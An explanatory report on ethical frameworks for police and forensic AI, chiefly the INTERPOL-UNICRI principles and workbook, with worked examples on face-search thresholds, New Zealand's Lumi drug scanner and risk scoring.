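# Ethical frameworks for AI in forensic science and criminal investigation

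## What police and forensic AI does, and what an ethical framework is

Police forces and forensic laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, sort the contents of seized phones, compare traces from crime scenes, score people and places for risk, and draft or summarise documents. An ethical framework for these tools is a set of principles, such as privacy and fairness, together with procedures for applying them to particular systems. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, wrote one for police agencies worldwide, *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024). National governments, police bodies and researchers have written others. Most of them cover a system's whole life cycle, from planning through development or purchase to use, monitoring and withdrawal.

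The US Department of Justice, in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), used a definition of AI that excludes no system for being too simple, and observed that most criminal-justice AI at the time was conventional statistics such as regression. Language models have since become common. Researchers led by Northumbria University mapped the criminal justice system of England and Wales and counted 70 tools, 27 of them live and just over half bought from commercial vendors. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers relied on published information and on interviews that some forces declined. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *England and Wales* that about 40% of the mapped tools generate new content for at least one task.

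### Kinds of tool

Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, sort tools by their input, their output and the kind of inference that connects the two. Analysis recognises or converts something already in the input, as when software matches a face or turns speech into text. Synthesis combines data to predict or profile. Generation produces new content from an instruction. The scheme also makes it easy to see when one tool's output becomes another's input. If transcription software mishears a word in a recorded interview and a language model then summarises the transcript, the mistake carries over into the summary.

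Face search takes a picture of an unknown person and returns pictures of known people who look similar. Triage software searches the whole contents of a seized phone or computer and selects files or conversations for a person to look at first. Commercial forensic software already does this for pictures, audio and chats, as Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence*. They say that, besides saving time, the software lets analysts read less of a person's irrelevant private material and see fewer images of child abuse. They also warn that experts cannot rely on the algorithms completely, because deepfake images, among other things, can fool the algorithms.

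Laboratory classification takes a trace, often with a reference sample, and returns a category or a degree of similarity. In voice comparison, for example, software takes two recordings and returns a yes or no on whether the same person speaks in both. A yes-or-no answer is usually based on a probability, and somebody chose the threshold at which it becomes a yes. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has paid for a trial that matches footwear evidence to a national database, according to its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

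Offender risk tools use a person's records to produce a number or a risk band. West Yorkshire Police use one that scores how likely an individual is to reoffend, Statewatch reports. Crime-location forecasts use the places and times of past offences, sometimes with other data such as the weather, to predict where more will occur. Both depend heavily on past police records. Arrest records reflect where officers looked as well as where people offended, and a model cannot easily separate the two. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) conclude in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* that tools built on arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial and socioeconomic disparities, citing experience with predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago.

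Language models take an instruction, usually with a document attached, and return new text. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that such models could do within about five years. Police forces are already trying out many of them. A model might answer an officer's question about policy, translate an interview, turn a transcript into a witness statement in chronological order, or identify the elements of an offence that a statement does not cover. Mistakes can be hard to spot because an error in a draft statement may be a fluent sentence that the witness never said.

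### A face search, step by step

Suppose a shop's camera films a robbery. An investigator picks a still that shows the robber's face, called the probe image, and sends it to an operator trained to use the search software. The operator runs it against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to the probe image and ranks the photographs from most to least similar. The operator then sees a candidate list of the top-ranked photographs. Two settings limit this list: the maximum number of photographs to return and the match threshold, which is the minimum score a photograph needs to be returned.

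Suppose the three highest scores are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77, each for a different man. A threshold of 0.80 returns two men, 0.90 returns one, and 0.95 returns none. If the robber is the man who scored 0.84, a threshold of 0.90 excludes him and shows the operator only an innocent man. If the police have never photographed the robber, an empty list is the correct result. Without a threshold, the software would still return the nearest faces, all of them wrong. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, makes this point in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its test of the algorithm that the police database uses.

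The National Physical Laboratory defines the score as a numerical value of similarity and notes that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean a 91% chance that the police have found the robber. INTERPOL and UNICRI nevertheless treat the score as a probability when they explain a threshold of 99% as the system being 99% confident that two pictures show the same person.

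The operator then compares the faces by eye and decides whether any of them match. If one seems to, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and follows the usual investigation process, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). This after-the-event search is called retrospective facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police alone ran 31,078 such searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to figures the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) obtained from the Home Office. Live facial recognition also uses a threshold, but it compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. When there is an alert, nearby officers compare two images and decide then and there whether to approach the person.

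### Leads, evidence and interventions

The search in the example produced an investigative lead, a name to check. A lead gives officers a reason to look somewhere but proves nothing. Evidence is material that a party presents to a court to prove a fact, and the other side can challenge it. An intervention is something the state does to a person, such as a stop, an arrest, a charge or closer supervision.

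The same error does more harm in some of these roles than in others, depending on how much people check the output before acting on it. Suppose the software puts an innocent man at the top of the candidate list. If the operator sees that the faces differ and rejects him, he has lost very little, though a stranger has looked at his custody photograph. If an investigator follows him up and learns that he was in hospital on the day, the police have wasted some hours and pried into his life. If officers arrest him before they check, he loses his liberty for hours that no later correction can restore. If a prosecutor presents the match in court as proof of identity, he may be convicted while the robber stays free.

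Calder and colleagues describe similar ways that language models could cause harm. At the intelligence stage, a summary that drops or misreads a fact can stop an inquiry or start one that isn't justified. Errors can also affect the charging decision. In more serious cases in England and Wales, prosecutors ask whether they have enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A detail that a model adds to a witness statement can push a weak case past the evidence test. In a strong case, the defence may find such an addition at trial and make the witness look unreliable, causing a sound prosecution to fail. Excluding the bad material does not fully solve the problem, because over 90% of criminal cases end in the magistrates' courts, where the people who rule evidence inadmissible also decide guilt and have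 already seen it. The researchers worked out these scenarios from court procedure, so the scenarios show how harm could occur but not how often it does.

Practitioners who met under PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind the Northumbria map, broadly agreed that AI works best as triage, helping people find relevant material in large amounts of data while people make the final judgment. That is sensible advice, but triage is hard to keep separate from evidence and decisions. A conversation that triage software finds on a phone may become an exhibit, and stricter rules then apply. Sanna and colleagues explain that examiners have to keep the original device unaltered, work on a copy and log every step. The conversations that the software ranked low matter too, since one of them might have helped the defence. Risk scores fit the advice worst, because they can directly inform a decision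 about how closely to supervise somebody, with no investigation of a past offence in between.

### Five principles and four values

According to UNICRI, the INTERPOL-UNICRI principles are part of a toolkit that the European Union helped fund and that also contains questionnaires and a workbook. Five core principles define responsible use, and the instrumental principles are the means of achieving them.

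| Core principle | What it asks of an agency | Instrumental principles |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow the law, including human rights law, at every stage | Legitimacy, necessity and proportionality |
| Minimization of harm | Prevent, remove or reduce harm to people, society and the environment | Robustness and safety; accuracy; human and environmental well-being; efficiency |
| Human autonomy | Protect people's capacity to govern themselves | Human control and oversight; human agency; privacy; transparency and explainability |
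| Fairness | Treat people and groups justly and without discrimination | Equality and non-discrimination; protection of vulnerable groups; diversity and accessibility; contestability and redress |
| Good governance | Set up structures for audit and responsibility | Traceability and auditability; accountability |

Four values recur in almost every framework for police AI: privacy, fairness, explainability and accountability. Only fairness is a core principle in INTERPOL and UNICRI's framework. It places privacy under human autonomy, on the reasoning that people need a private sphere to run their own lives. Privacy covers a person's body and mind, relationships, home and personal data, and it protects victims, bystanders and officers as well as suspects. INTERPOL and UNICRI give the example of software that scans phones seized in child sexual abuse investigations. The software scans messages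 from everyone the suspect wrote to, including victims. Before buying it, an agency should find a legal basis for the intrusion, identify a legitimate goal, check that the goal requires the tool, look for a less intrusive way, and weigh the remaining intrusion against the benefit. Lawyers often call all five tests proportionality, but INTERPOL and UNICRI use the word only for the last two. The scanning must also stop once the investigation closes.

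Explainability means that the people who use a system, or are affected by it, can understand how and why it reached a particular result. Transparency means disclosing that the police use the system, what it is for, what data it was trained on, and what its limits are. A police force could disclose all of this about its face-search software and still have nobody who can explain why two faces received a similarity score of 0.91.

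Fairness requires both just, non-discriminatory treatment (substantive fairness) and the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress (procedural fairness). Under this definition, a tool that makes equally few mistakes for every ethnic group could still be unfair if the people it wrongly flags have no way to object. Accountability means that others can clearly determine who is responsible for a decision made with AI and for its consequences. In practice, this depends on records of the input, the model, the settings, the output, the user and the date.

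These values can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to explain, and disclosure may expose private data. INTERPOL and UNICRI allow agencies to trade one instrumental principle against another if they record the choice and always uphold the core principles. Read literally, this lets an agency give up some privacy but no fairness, which is a strange ranking for a tool that searches phones. Human rights law limits this trade-off because privacy is also a legal right, so the principle of lawfulness protects it too.

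### Law, standards, policy and guidance

How much any of this binds a police force depends on the kind of document it appears in. Legislatures and courts make law, and a person can go to court to enforce it. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010 apply to police AI, although neither deals with it specifically. A technical standard sets out an agreed way to do or measure something. The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing biometric systems. This standard sets out how to measure a face-search tool's errors, but not how many errors are acceptable. Agency policy is a force's own rules for its staff. Voluntary guidance is advice that an agency can choose whether to follow, such as the INTERPOL-UNICRI principles, whose disclaimer describes the contents as "for information purposes only".

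Documents can move from one class to another. A chief constable can adopt guidance as force policy, and a legislature can give legal force to a standard. In *AI in policing*, the law reform charity JUSTICE calls for a new independent body to set standards for police AI in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator already does for forensic science. For now, chief officers in England and Wales make each deployment decision, meaning a decision to start, refuse, change, pause or end operational use. The government has set up a national centre, PoliceAI, to test tools on their behalf, but the Home Office says in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that the centre will not make ethical judgements on whether a force should use a tool.

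### The gap between principle and practice

There is little disagreement about the principles themselves. The Future Policing Institute, an American organisation led by a former police chief, issued its own set in 2026 to complement local law and agency policy. HSToday's *Future Policing Institute Releases Guiding Principles for AI in Law Enforcement* summarises them as calling for human judgment in arrests and the use of force, regular audits for bias, and plain-language public information about the tools in use. INTERPOL and UNICRI would agree with all of these, and so would the British government in its stated policy, which calls for police AI to be lawful, ethical and transparent, with clear accountability.

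An operator examining a probe image needs to know which threshold to apply to a blurred still, how many candidates to examine, who gives the second opinion, and what to put in the case file if the two people disagree. Nobody can work out these answers from the word "fairness". Calder and colleagues find that British policing has high-level guidance but lacks specific, practical advice on how AI errors affect the progress of a case. Warren and colleagues find that American justice leaders often have no clear criteria for judging whether a tool is appropriate, effective, transparent or equitable.

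Frameworks are meant to close this gap by turning principles into tasks, each with a person responsible for it and a stage at which it is due. But police may not follow a written procedure. England and Wales already have a national decision-making model for buying police technology. Statewatch reports that William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, said he had found "no evidence" that forces follow it.

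## How guidelines assign tasks to roles and life-cycle stages

INTERPOL and UNICRI try to close this gap with forms. Their toolkit has seven parts and a user guide, according to INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024). The most practical part is their *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024), a set of exercises that a project team completes as a system moves through its life cycle.

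The process is much the same at every stage. The agency picks a team, which should include people who understand the technical, legal and ethical sides of the project. The team starts a cover sheet with the project manager's name and signature, then works through the stage's exercises with inside or outside experts. The most suitable unit in the agency fills in or signs off each exercise. For example, the legal department might handle the questions about lawful authority. The team makes any changes the answers show are needed and gives the workbook to the person or group responsible for approving the decision. For each stage, one person signs the cover sheet to confirm that the exercises are complete, and the person who checked them adds a name and date.

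### Planning

Suppose a police force is considering face-search software like that used on the robber's picture. At the planning stage, its team has seven exercises to complete. The first is a set of questions about each of the five core principles. Under lawfulness, the team identifies the legal basis for searching people's photographs and applies the tests of necessity and proportionality. Under accuracy, it sets the minimum accuracy the force will accept. Setting this minimum before seeing any products makes it harder for the force to lower it later for one it likes.

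Next, the team lists everyone who will run the system or be affected by it, and plans how to involve them. It then compares the force's current performance with the performance it wants. This may show that the force doesn't need AI. If investigators wait three weeks for a face comparison because only two people can do one, training a third person might solve the problem. In the fourth exercise, on the value of the system, the team also considers whether the force could solve the problem another way.

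The fifth exercise covers how to obtain the system, what it will cost and how long it will take. INTERPOL and UNICRI want the estimate to include training and maintenance as well as the purchase. They also tell agencies to end a project that turns out not to work, however much they have already spent on it. In the sixth exercise, the team looks for ways people could abuse the system. INTERPOL and UNICRI distinguish misuse (improper use) from unauthorised use (use without permission). For example, an operator who submits an artist's sketch to software built for photographs probably misuses it, while an officer who borrows the operator's password is an unauthorised user.

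In the last planning exercise, the team assesses risk. It first completes INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire*, which covers possible harm to individuals, groups and society and how likely each harm is. The team then sorts the risks into extreme, high, medium and low, and proposes a response to each. The force can accept, reduce, avoid, monitor, audit or report a risk, and will usually combine several of these. A manager then signs and dates the response.

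### What the decision form records

The first exercise at every stage ends with the same two-part form. In the first part, the working team states whether the project sufficiently fulfils each core principle, justifies its answers, and suggests next steps. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that, "if possible", people who did not answer the earlier questions fill in this part. In the second part, management ticks "proceed", "do not proceed" or "take steps to improve the following principle(s)", then signs and dates the form.

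Each decision applies to only one stage. A force that ticks "proceed" at the end of planning has agreed to start looking for a supplier, and it has to answer the questions again before it buys the software and when it deploys it. At deployment, "do not proceed" can mean switching off a system that officers already rely on.

The team writes its assessment on the form separately from management, so the file preserves any disagreement between them. Suppose the team writes that the software fails on fairness because the supplier has no error rates for older women, and the chief officer ticks "proceed" anyway. A later auditor can see that the chief overruled the team but not why, because the management part has no space for reasons. INTERPOL and UNICRI also do not define "sufficiently fulfilled", so two forces could give the same answers and reach opposite conclusions. An agency could add a line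 for reasons to the form. Defining "sufficiently fulfilled" is harder, because the agency would have to decide in advance what evidence is enough.

### Building or buying

An agency that builds its own system does five exercises at the next stage, two of which are specific to development. One is a data check, in which the team works out who collected the training data, whether the agency may lawfully use it, what is missing from it and whether it is biased. In the other, the team records how it trained the model and how the model performed, first in the laboratory and then under real conditions, so that the agency can later explain the system to others.

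Some data creates a problem that documentation cannot solve. A model that detects images of child sexual abuse would normally need such images for training. INTERPOL and UNICRI point out that an outside company would commit a crime in many countries merely by having access to them. They suggest synthetic data as one way to avoid this problem, provided the agency understands the issues first.

A police force that buys its software does four exercises, and its main work becomes getting evidence from the supplier. The team decided at the planning stage how accurate the face search had to be. It now asks the supplier to demonstrate that accuracy, show whether it is consistent across demographic groups, and explain how it varies with the conditions of use. The team also finds out whether anyone independent of the supplier ran the tests. Results from passport photographs would be of limited help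 to a force that mostly has blurred stills from shop cameras.

The procurement checklist also covers the contract. Before signing, the force looks for confidentiality or intellectual property terms that would stop it from auditing the algorithm, test data or code, and checks that the supplier must train users and provide regular software upgrades. It also sets criteria for judging bias, decides whether bidders must hand over their evaluation results, and plans its own tests in the laboratory and, if possible, in the field. These duties matter more than the rest of the checklist, such as approving invoices, because a force has most power over a supplier before it signs. If it accepts a contract that forbids independent testing, its monitoring team cannot easily regain that right later.

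### Use, monitoring and withdrawal

The use and monitoring stage begins when the agency installs the system and lasts for as long as the system is available, even if nobody uses it. This stage also has four exercises. The deployment checklist covers whether to introduce the system in phases, who is responsible for installing it correctly, who will monitor it, who could audit it and what training people need. The questions on the principles now concern daily practice. The force has to describe how it tests accuracy during use and measures whether operators rely on the software too much, how operators report errors, and whether the system logs what users do.

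At each stage after planning, the team also revisits its risk assessment. It checks whether the system's purpose or surroundings have changed and whether the earlier responses are working, and it can propose new responses to management. If monitoring reveals a fault or a conflict with the principles, the agency can return the system to planning for improvement or withdraw it.

INTERPOL and UNICRI include withdrawing a system from use in their life-cycle diagram, but give it no separate exercises and no line on the cover sheet. The team names the people who would decommission the system during planning, and sets out a plan for decommissioning it "should this become necessary" at later stages. The agency decides what the plan contains. For a face-search tool, it would need to cover at least what happens to the photographs and search logs, whether the supplier keeps copies, and who tells prosecutors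 about open cases that began with a search. A force that deletes the logs to protect privacy might also delete records that a defendant needs for an appeal.

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024), written for chiefs of police and other senior managers, gives the main guidance on when to stop using an AI system. It advises agencies to set measures of success in advance and to have procedures ready to halt, recalibrate or decommission a system that misses them. A change in the law or public opposition can also be a reason to stop. This is good advice, but it leaves agencies to choose the measures and to decide how bad a result must be before they have to act.

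### Roles and duties

Most of the workbook's roles come from its stakeholder planning exercise, where the team names the end users, developers, programme manager, monitoring team and possible independent auditors. The roadmap adds the risk owner, the person or team with authority to respond to a risk and accountable for the response. The chief appoints a risk executive, who writes a risk management policy that identifies the risk owners and sets aside time and money for their work.

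The table below brings together duties that INTERPOL and UNICRI mention or imply in different parts of the toolkit, which does not include full job descriptions for these people. An empty cell means the role has no clear duty at that stage.

| Role | Planning | Development or procurement | Use and monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | | Explain the policing task to developers | Report errors | |
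| Developer | | Document training and test results | Correct errors | |
| Programme manager | Sign the project cover sheet | Arrange a fit with existing technology | Authorise use | |
| Monitoring team | | Adjust the system during development | Track performance against set measures | Take the system out of service |
| Independent auditor | | Check for bias before purchase | Check compliance with the principles | |
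| Risk owner | Respond to the first risk assessment | Update the response with new information | Reassess when circumstances change | |

The withdrawal column is nearly empty. The table also omits the manager who ticks "proceed", because INTERPOL and UNICRI do not list that person among the stakeholders. They ask in a single question, under the heading of programme manager, who is in charge of the project and who authorises use of the system. The workbook does not prevent one officer from running the project, authorising the system's use and signing the management decision.

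### Measuring an agency's readiness

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) is meant to show an agency, before a project starts, whether it has people to fill these roles. It contains 57 statements about the agency: 18 on culture, 21 on people and expertise, and 18 on processes. A senior officer scores each from 0 (untrue, or don't know) to 4 (very true), adds up the scores for each group, and reads off one of five levels of readiness. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that at least two people do this separately and that the agency keep the more conservative result.

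Counting "don't know" as zero is a good rule, since it stops an agency from earning points for answers it doesn't have. The culture score is easier to inflate. Eleven of its 18 statements are mostly about what the agency understands, considers or is prepared for, such as "We understand that our use of AI systems may have negative consequences". An agency could give itself 4 for all eleven and 0 for the other seven, which include training its users and having a responsible AI strategy. Its total would be 44 out of 72, enough for level 4.

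The levels also mix careful practice with heavy use of AI. INTERPOL and UNICRI describe a level 4 agency as one that has moved from simple tasks to complex ones such as surveillance and facial recognition. A force that examined facial recognition thoroughly and rejected it would not fit this description, although it might have followed the workbook more closely than a force that bought the software.

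In Report.az's *UNICRI*, an interview about Azerbaijan's plans for police AI, a UNICRI representative defended the emphasis on culture, arguing that readiness depends much more on people than on technology. The roadmap includes some evidence from body-worn cameras. Many officers refused to switch them on because they believed the cameras were only meant to get them into trouble. Agencies responded with mandatory policies, financial incentives and discipline. Assigning a duty on paper does not guarantee that people will perform it, which is also a reason to distrust a high score for good intentions.

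### A framework for forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories face a similar shortage of practical instructions. Stacey, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science*, reviewed existing AI guidelines and found that they shared many principles but lacked the detail an organisation needs to apply them. Their own framework consists of a questionnaire, a guidelines document and a project register. They developed it at New Zealand's government forensic institute, called ESR until July 2025 and now PHF Science.

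Sheppard (2023), in *Institute of Environmental Science and Research inspired by the Algorithm Charter*, explains how the guidelines, questionnaire and register fit together. The guidelines describe the purpose of the process and how to carry it out. The questionnaire sets out what a project team must consider over the life of the project. Staff use it to identify risks, record how they will reduce them, and go through assessment and approval across five stages: design, development, piloting, implementation and monitoring. The register lists the institute's AI projects that are in progress or in use.

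Each INTERPOL-UNICRI workbook covers only one project. The register lets a laboratory director see all the projects together and notice, for instance, that two of them depend on the same data or that nobody has reviewed one of them for three years. The separate pilot stage is also useful because it gives the institute results from real conditions before it comes to depend on the tool.

A register only works if staff recognise which projects belong in it. If a laboratory analyst thinks of a tool as ordinary software, nobody will open the questionnaire. The framework developed from New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a 2020 commitment by government agencies to use algorithms safely and openly. An independent review of the charter, published on data.govt.nz, found that most agencies valued it but many struggled to decide what counted as an algorithm.

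### Lumi Drug Scan through the five stages

Stacey and colleagues illustrate the framework with Lumi Drug Scan, a handheld device that New Zealand police use to identify illegal drugs. Before Lumi, an officer who found a bag of white powder had to rely on judgment or wait for a laboratory. Now the officer places the sample on the device, which scans it with near-infrared light that different substances absorb differently. The device sends the scan to a model in the cloud, and the result appears on the officer's phone within seconds.

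At the design stage, the institute needed to know who would use the device and for what. It designed Lumi for frontline officers from the outset, according to *Lumi™ Drug Scan*, an account by New Zealand's business and innovation ministry (MBIE). These officers are not chemists, so the app has to give an answer they can understand without interpreting a spectrum.

PHF Science reports that its data scientists built the algorithms from more than 500,000 scans of illegal drugs that its own laboratory had analysed, while MBIE puts the number at more than 600,000. These scans are a better starting point than arrest records because chemical analysis can establish what a sample contains.

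PHF Science puts Lumi's accuracy at over 95%, which could still mean almost 50 wrong results in every 1,000 scans. A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between missing a drug and identifying a harmless powder as one, though these errors have very different consequences for the person carrying the substance. A laboratory completing the questionnaire should therefore record the two errors separately for each drug.

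The pilot tested whether the device worked for officers. PHF Science's *Lumi Drug Scan passes major milestone* (2021) describes an evaluation in which most frontline officers who had used it reported "high confidence" in the service. Their confidence matters because officers won't use a tool they distrust, but it is weak evidence that the results were correct. An officer who issues a warning after a false positive may never learn of the mistake, and could remain just as confident.

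Police implemented Lumi nationwide in July 2022 after a six-month trial. PHF Science's *Lumi Drug Scan shortlisted for prestigious World Police award* lists cocaine, MDMA and methamphetamine as the drugs Lumi could then detect. The app either identifies a drug or gives an "unknown" result. A sample with an "unknown" result may still be harmful, because it could contain a drug that the model has not been trained to detect.

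According to an ESR product brochure, officers then decide whether charges would be in the public interest. Possible outcomes include a warning, a health referral and laboratory testing of evidential quality. The scan is therefore a lead when it results in a laboratory test, but it can also contribute directly to an intervention. If an officer gives a warning without a laboratory test, the Lumi scan may be the only chemical evidence that the powder was illegal.

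Police can send larger quantities to the laboratory for full analysis, and the institute could monitor errors by comparing each result with the original scan. This would leave out many small seizures and any "unknown" samples that officers did not send, so it might miss the mistakes that affect most people. Checking a random sample of all scans would give a fairer picture. Lumi also has a dashboard that shows police managers which drugs officers are finding and where. PHF Science presents it as a way to direct resources. That purpose is separate from finding errors and deserves its own entry in a risk assessment.

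Lumi is a favourable test for the framework because its task is narrow, the institute built the model itself, and a laboratory can check the answers. Sheppard managed Lumi and is one of Stacey's co-authors, so the example comes from people who knew the product well and had a stake in its success. He described the framework publicly in June 2023, eleven months after the national launch. Some of the worked example may therefore apply the questions to decisions the institute had already made, which is easier than using them to stop a project.

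### Other ways to divide the work

Some guidelines label each task with the people who should do it. *RAI Guidelines* (2023), which covers AI in general, labels each instruction with codes for three project phases and three types of role, along with the relevant parts of international standards and the EU's AI Act. In the first phase, two of the roles are responsible for setting up a way for people to report harm. All three roles are responsible for identifying harms throughout the project. The labels help engineers and managers quickly find the relevant instructions, but a task that everyone shares still needs one person responsible for finishing it.

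RTI International, an American research institute, has put more emphasis on bringing the different specialists together. Its *Harnessing AI for Forensics* (2025) describes a two-day symposium in Washington, partly funded by the US standards agency NIST. The programme (RTI International, 2025) includes speakers from crime laboratories, a county technology department and the Microsoft team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Participants shared their knowledge in small groups before an introduction to use cases, a risk management framework and AI tools. A laboratory can learn from such a discussion which skills it lacks, but it still has to assign the work afterwards.

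A formal standard may eventually make this assignment of tasks less optional. The proposed *New Practice for Establishing Governance for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the international standards organisation ASTM, would set minimum criteria for the documents forensic providers use to govern their use of AI. These criteria would cover roles, accountability, risk and the life cycle. An outside assessor could check a laboratory's documents against them, which is hard to do with a workbook that each agency may adapt as it likes.

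### Self-assessment and approval from inside

In all of these schemes, an agency that wants a tool can end up judging whether to adopt it. The project team has spent months on the work, the manager may have promised results, and both know a critical assessment will cause delay. RAIUK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, says "checkbox compliance" is a common weakness of AI toolkits because it gives people a false sense of security. Auditors help only if they examine the right things. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) identifies a gap between auditing standards and practices for probabilistic genotyping software, which laboratories use to interpret difficult DNA samples.

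INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend some safeguards for agencies that assess themselves. Separate staff should write the conclusions, two people should assess readiness, and independent auditors should examine the system. An oversight committee should have some independence from the agency's usual structures. Self-assessment also has advantages. Insiders know things outsiders do not, such as how tired an operator is at the end of a night shift, and a written self-assessment gives a later inspector something to check.

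These replies show that self-assessment is worth doing, but not that it can replace outside approval. The strongest protections are also the easiest to skip, because an agency may have nobody available to write separate conclusions and decides for itself whether to hire an auditor. For a tool that can lead to someone's arrest, a sensible minimum would be a reviewer whose career does not depend on the project and who has the power to send it back.

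### Suppliers who keep their knowledge

Much of the workbook depends on having someone present who can answer technical questions. When a police force buys off-the-shelf software, the people who chose the training data worked for another company, perhaps in another country, and may have since left. The supplier may also refuse to disclose the data, claiming it is a trade secret. RAIUK lists the assurance of purchased services among the issues that toolkits often fail to address.

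INTERPOL and UNICRI do address it, through the procurement questions and a warning that agencies should not depend entirely on suppliers. (The roadmap's sentence on this is missing a "not", so it reads as the opposite advice, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) They advise a force to keep enough technical skill in-house to monitor the system, report faults and halt it after a failure. A force can measure how often a face search fails without seeing the source code, by running the software on photographs of people whose identities it already knows and counting the mistakes.

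The readiness questionnaire's solution is less convincing. It makes prospective suppliers organise an independent audit of their own products, so the supplier would choose the auditor and probably pay for the audit. This is better than no audit, but a buyer should at least agree the auditor and the test conditions in advance. If the supplier refuses both disclosure and testing, the team cannot honestly write that the software satisfies the principles, and "do not proceed" is the right box to tick.

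### Small forces without specialists

A small force may have no data scientist, no ethics adviser and one lawyer. The roadmap lists technical, policing, legal and social expertise that would be hard to find in many large forces. For facial recognition alone, INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that users be trained forensic facial examiners. The review of New Zealand's Algorithm Charter found limited capacity inside agencies and among outside experts, so a force cannot assume it can hire help.

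INTERPOL and UNICRI reply that agencies can match the effort to the risk, give new duties to existing staff, and find partners in universities or other public bodies. A small agency can also assign the oversight committee's work to one or a few people. The two organizations acknowledge that this may create a bottleneck and that no individual has all the necessary expertise. The forms also depend on different people completing and checking the assessment, but under this arrangement the person who fills it in may be the only one qualified to check it.

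Sharing the technical work between forces seems a better answer. A national body such as Britain's PoliceAI can test a product once, so that ten small forces do not each have to test it. Each force would still have to examine its own images, staff and reasons for buying. A force that cannot do this, alone or with another force, has a good reason to wait.

### Updates after approval

Sign-off covers the system only as it was on the day it was approved. Suppliers keep changing their products, sometimes to fix faults or improve accuracy, and a new version may behave differently. Suppose our force approved its face search with a match threshold of 0.80. After an update, the same two photographs might score 0.76 instead of 0.84, and the right man would drop off the candidate list even though nobody had changed the settings. Updates are easier to miss with a cloud service like Lumi's, because the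 supplier can change the model without installing anything on an officer's device.

The workbook treats upgrades mainly as something a force should make sure it receives. Its prompts for reviewing risk cover changes in the system's use and environment but don't specifically mention a new version of the model. However, INTERPOL and UNICRI call for continuous monitoring and for reassessing risk whenever relevant circumstances change, which includes a new model. They also suggest that agencies publish the software's name and version, which would let outsiders notice an update.

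That general duty works only if the monitoring team knows about the change. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the force of each change, describe it and keep the old version available while the force tests the new one. The team could run both versions on a fixed set of test photographs and compare the results. If the errors or scores have shifted, it would send the workbook back to management for another decision before operators switch. If an urgent security fix cannot wait, the force could install it and limit how officers use the results until the tests are complete.

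## Methods for scoring risks and deciding whether a use is justified

A manager has to decide how much risk is too much before ticking "proceed" or "do not proceed". INTERPOL and UNICRI use numerical scores for part of this decision. Their risk questionnaire contains 24 pairs of questions, each about one way a system could harm people, such as inaccurate results or a lack of redress. For each pair, the project team scores the likelihood and impact of the harm, each from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores.

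| Likelihood | Insignificant impact (1) | Limited (2) | Moderate (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (5) | 5 medium | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| Likely (4) | 4 medium | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Possible (3) | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 low | 4 medium | 6 medium | 8 high | 10 high |
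| Very unlikely (1) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 medium | 5 medium |

Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. An extreme risk calls for urgent action, which can mean redesigning the system or giving it up. The team sends each score to the risk owner with an explanation, and repeats the questionnaire after the agency has tried to reduce the risk.

### Scoring a wrongful arrest

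Suppose a police team assessing face-search software reaches the question about harm from inaccurate results. The team imagines officers arresting an innocent man because he came top of a candidate list. It rates this as possible (3) and severe (4), and multiplies the two ratings to get 12, a high risk.

The force responds by refusing to search blurred stills and having a second trained operator check every match. The team now thinks a wrongful arrest is very unlikely (1), which brings the score down to 4. That is still a medium risk, and INTERPOL and UNICRI say that an agency should accept only low ones. The likelihood score is already at its minimum, so making the software more accurate cannot lower the risk score, and the force has to reduce the impact as well.

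The force could reduce the impact by forbidding officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone. Officers might then visit and question an innocent man instead of holding him overnight in a cell. INTERPOL and UNICRI define a moderate harm as one that is significant but fairly easy to recover from with the right corrective action. If the team decides that the visit fits this description, the impact and the risk score both fall to 3, and the force can accept the risk.

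This result depends on how the team defines the harm it is scoring. The ban on arrests makes the typical wrong match less harmful, but an officer could ignore the ban, and the arrest would then be as severe as before. A team that scores "harm from a wrong match" gets 3, while a team that scores "wrongful arrest" cannot go below 4. The questionnaire allows either reading, since its examples of harm from inaccuracy range from wrongful arrests to wasted police time.

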